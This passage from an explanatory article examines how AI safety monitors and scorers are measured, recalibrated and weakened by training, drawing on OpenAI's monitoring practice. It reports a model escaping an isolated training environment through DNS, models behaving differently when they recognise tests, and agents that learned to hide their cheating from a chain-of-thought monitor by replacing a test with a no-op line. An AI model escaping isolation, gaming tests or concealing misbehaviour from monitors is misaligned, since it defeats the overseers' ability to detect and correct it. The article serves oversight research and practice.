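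The lead time also depends on someone responding. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic go out only during working hours, and those for internal use of Codex are switched off. An alert held from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday would be 63 hours old, about twice the lead time in the replay. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

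An incident in September is better evidence because the monitors were live. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this was another escape from isolation, so it is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle very different failures. It also can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because a similar incident that the monitors missed might never have become known.

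OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6, although OpenAI attributes part of the difference to a prompt it had optimised for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's account gives no detection rates. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October 2026 that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, had found several vulnerabilities in an earlier version of the monitoring system.

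### What each measurement can miss

In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways of measuring whether its models behave as intended: fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The company often writes a fixed test after identifying a failure, such as an agent getting around an explicit refusal of permission. Such tests can show whether a known problem has returned in a new model, but they cover only the failures and environments that somebody chose.

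A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI studied models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluation is testing. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. In the terms used for risk scorers, the tests had some discrimination but poor calibration, because they overstated the rate of misbehaviour.

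An operator could correct such a rate with labels from real use, but the correction might not last. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. If the new model behaves differently as a result, the old relationship between test results and real behaviour no longer holds.

Observing real use avoids artificial environments and covers many more situations, but a count of flagged cases includes only what the monitors detect. Agents that search for misbehaviour can find failures that ordinary use or fixed tests would not reveal. According to RBC-Ukraine's report on OpenAI's December account, these agents' findings depend on their methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the failures occur in practice. If such an agent provokes a harmful output in 40 of 100 attempts, the operator can use those outputs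 to train the scorer but shouldn't set a base rate of 40%.

### When the scores train the model

So far, the scorer and its labels have had no effect on what the monitored model does. A developer could use them to train that model, for instance by giving it a lower reward whenever the scorer flags its output. The model could then raise its reward either by producing less harm or by producing harm that the scorer doesn't recognise.

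OpenAI demonstrated the problem in 2025 experiments with programming agents. The researchers lowered an agent's reward whenever a monitor found evidence of cheating in the agent's chain of thought. This agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. An agent trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests and then did so, while one trained with it discussed harmless-looking details of the code and then replaced a test with a line that did nothing.

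In these experiments, the monitor read only the agent's chain of thought, not its actions, which made cheating easier to hide. A monitor that also saw the code could have caught some of the cheating. But any monitor misjudges some outputs, and training against it rewards the model for producing them.

In the invented month, suppose a developer penalises flagged outputs, and training halves the number of harmful outputs from 1,000 to 500. The scorer now flags only 25 of them, along with the usual 1,400 harmless ones, so the number of harmful outputs that reviewers find in the queue has fallen by 96%. Precision has dropped from 30% to under 2%, and a new recalibration map would give flagged outputs a very low probability of being harmful. An operator might reasonably conclude that the queue was no longer worth reading, even though the scorer's sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 5% and it now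 misses 475 harmful outputs.

Removing flagged examples from the training data could have a similar effect. If harmful behaviour earns a reward and the developer discards only the cases that the scorer flags, training still reinforces the other cases. Diario TI reports that OpenAI therefore does not remove flagged training samples or change their rewards. OpenAI's monitors run separately from training.

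Under this practice, a model may keep earning rewards for behaviour that the monitors have already found. A developer can address this by fixing the task rather than penalising the model's reasoning. In the 2025 work, an agent discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its training environments. OpenAI's researchers fixed the bugs that made them possible, and the cheating rate fell sharply after each fix.

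Developers can also break a policy against training on chains of thought by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that automated graders had access to the chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI now evaluates that ability during training and before deployment.

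Even without penalties for individual outputs, a developer who keeps only the training runs with few flags favours models that the monitors rate as safe, whether or not they are. Choosing among a few runs exerts much weaker pressure than adjusting the reward on every flagged output, but it is still a reason to keep a second scorer that has no influence on training decisions. If flags from the first scorer fall while the second detects as much harm as before, the model has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first.

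### Warning signs and responses

A change in the distribution of scores is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it needs no labels. An operator can compare the share of outputs in each score band from month to month, separately for each type of task. A sudden rise in one band might come from new users, a new model or a fault in the scorer. The operator should label a random sample from that band before changing its threshold.

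This check would miss the 300 outputs in the earlier example. About half of the month's million outputs have the same score, and that count would vary randomly by about 500 even if the traffic didn't change. A change in feature activations could be easier to see if the scorer has a normally rare feature that is active in the new outputs.

A harmful output found in a random audit deserves attention even when the total looks normal. With 400 misses in the month, an audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs would find two or more about 6% of the time by chance, so finding two is only weak evidence that misses have increased. Their content may be more informative. If a harmful output is of a kind missing from the existing labels, the operator should search for similar outputs and work out why the scorer missed them.

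An unexplained user report calls for the same investigation. Suppose a user complains about a dangerous answer that scored 0.0004. If a relevant feature was active but had no weight, refitting the scorer may be enough. If no relevant feature was active, the operator needs a new feature or another scorer. If the scorer never received a reported answer, the operator has to fix the coverage.

After a change to the monitored model, the operator should collect fresh labels before relying on the old map. Labelling 100 random outputs from each of the three flagged bands takes 20 hours. In the middle band, this gives a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 40% to 25%. If the odds of harm have changed by about the same factor in every band, a new base rate is the likely cause, and the simple correction may be enough. If only one band has changed,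 the operator should compare outputs of the same kind from before and after the change. For example, if 10% of recipes are still harmful, the mix has probably changed. If the share has risen to 30%, the link has probably changed, provided that reviewers' standards have stayed the same.

The fresh labels should also include unflagged outputs, since a new model's novel failures may all have low scores. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Both reviews are good times to collect new labels, because fewer people are exposed to the model's mistakes then. The operator would still need to collect labels again after release, when customers start using the model for tasks that employees never tried.
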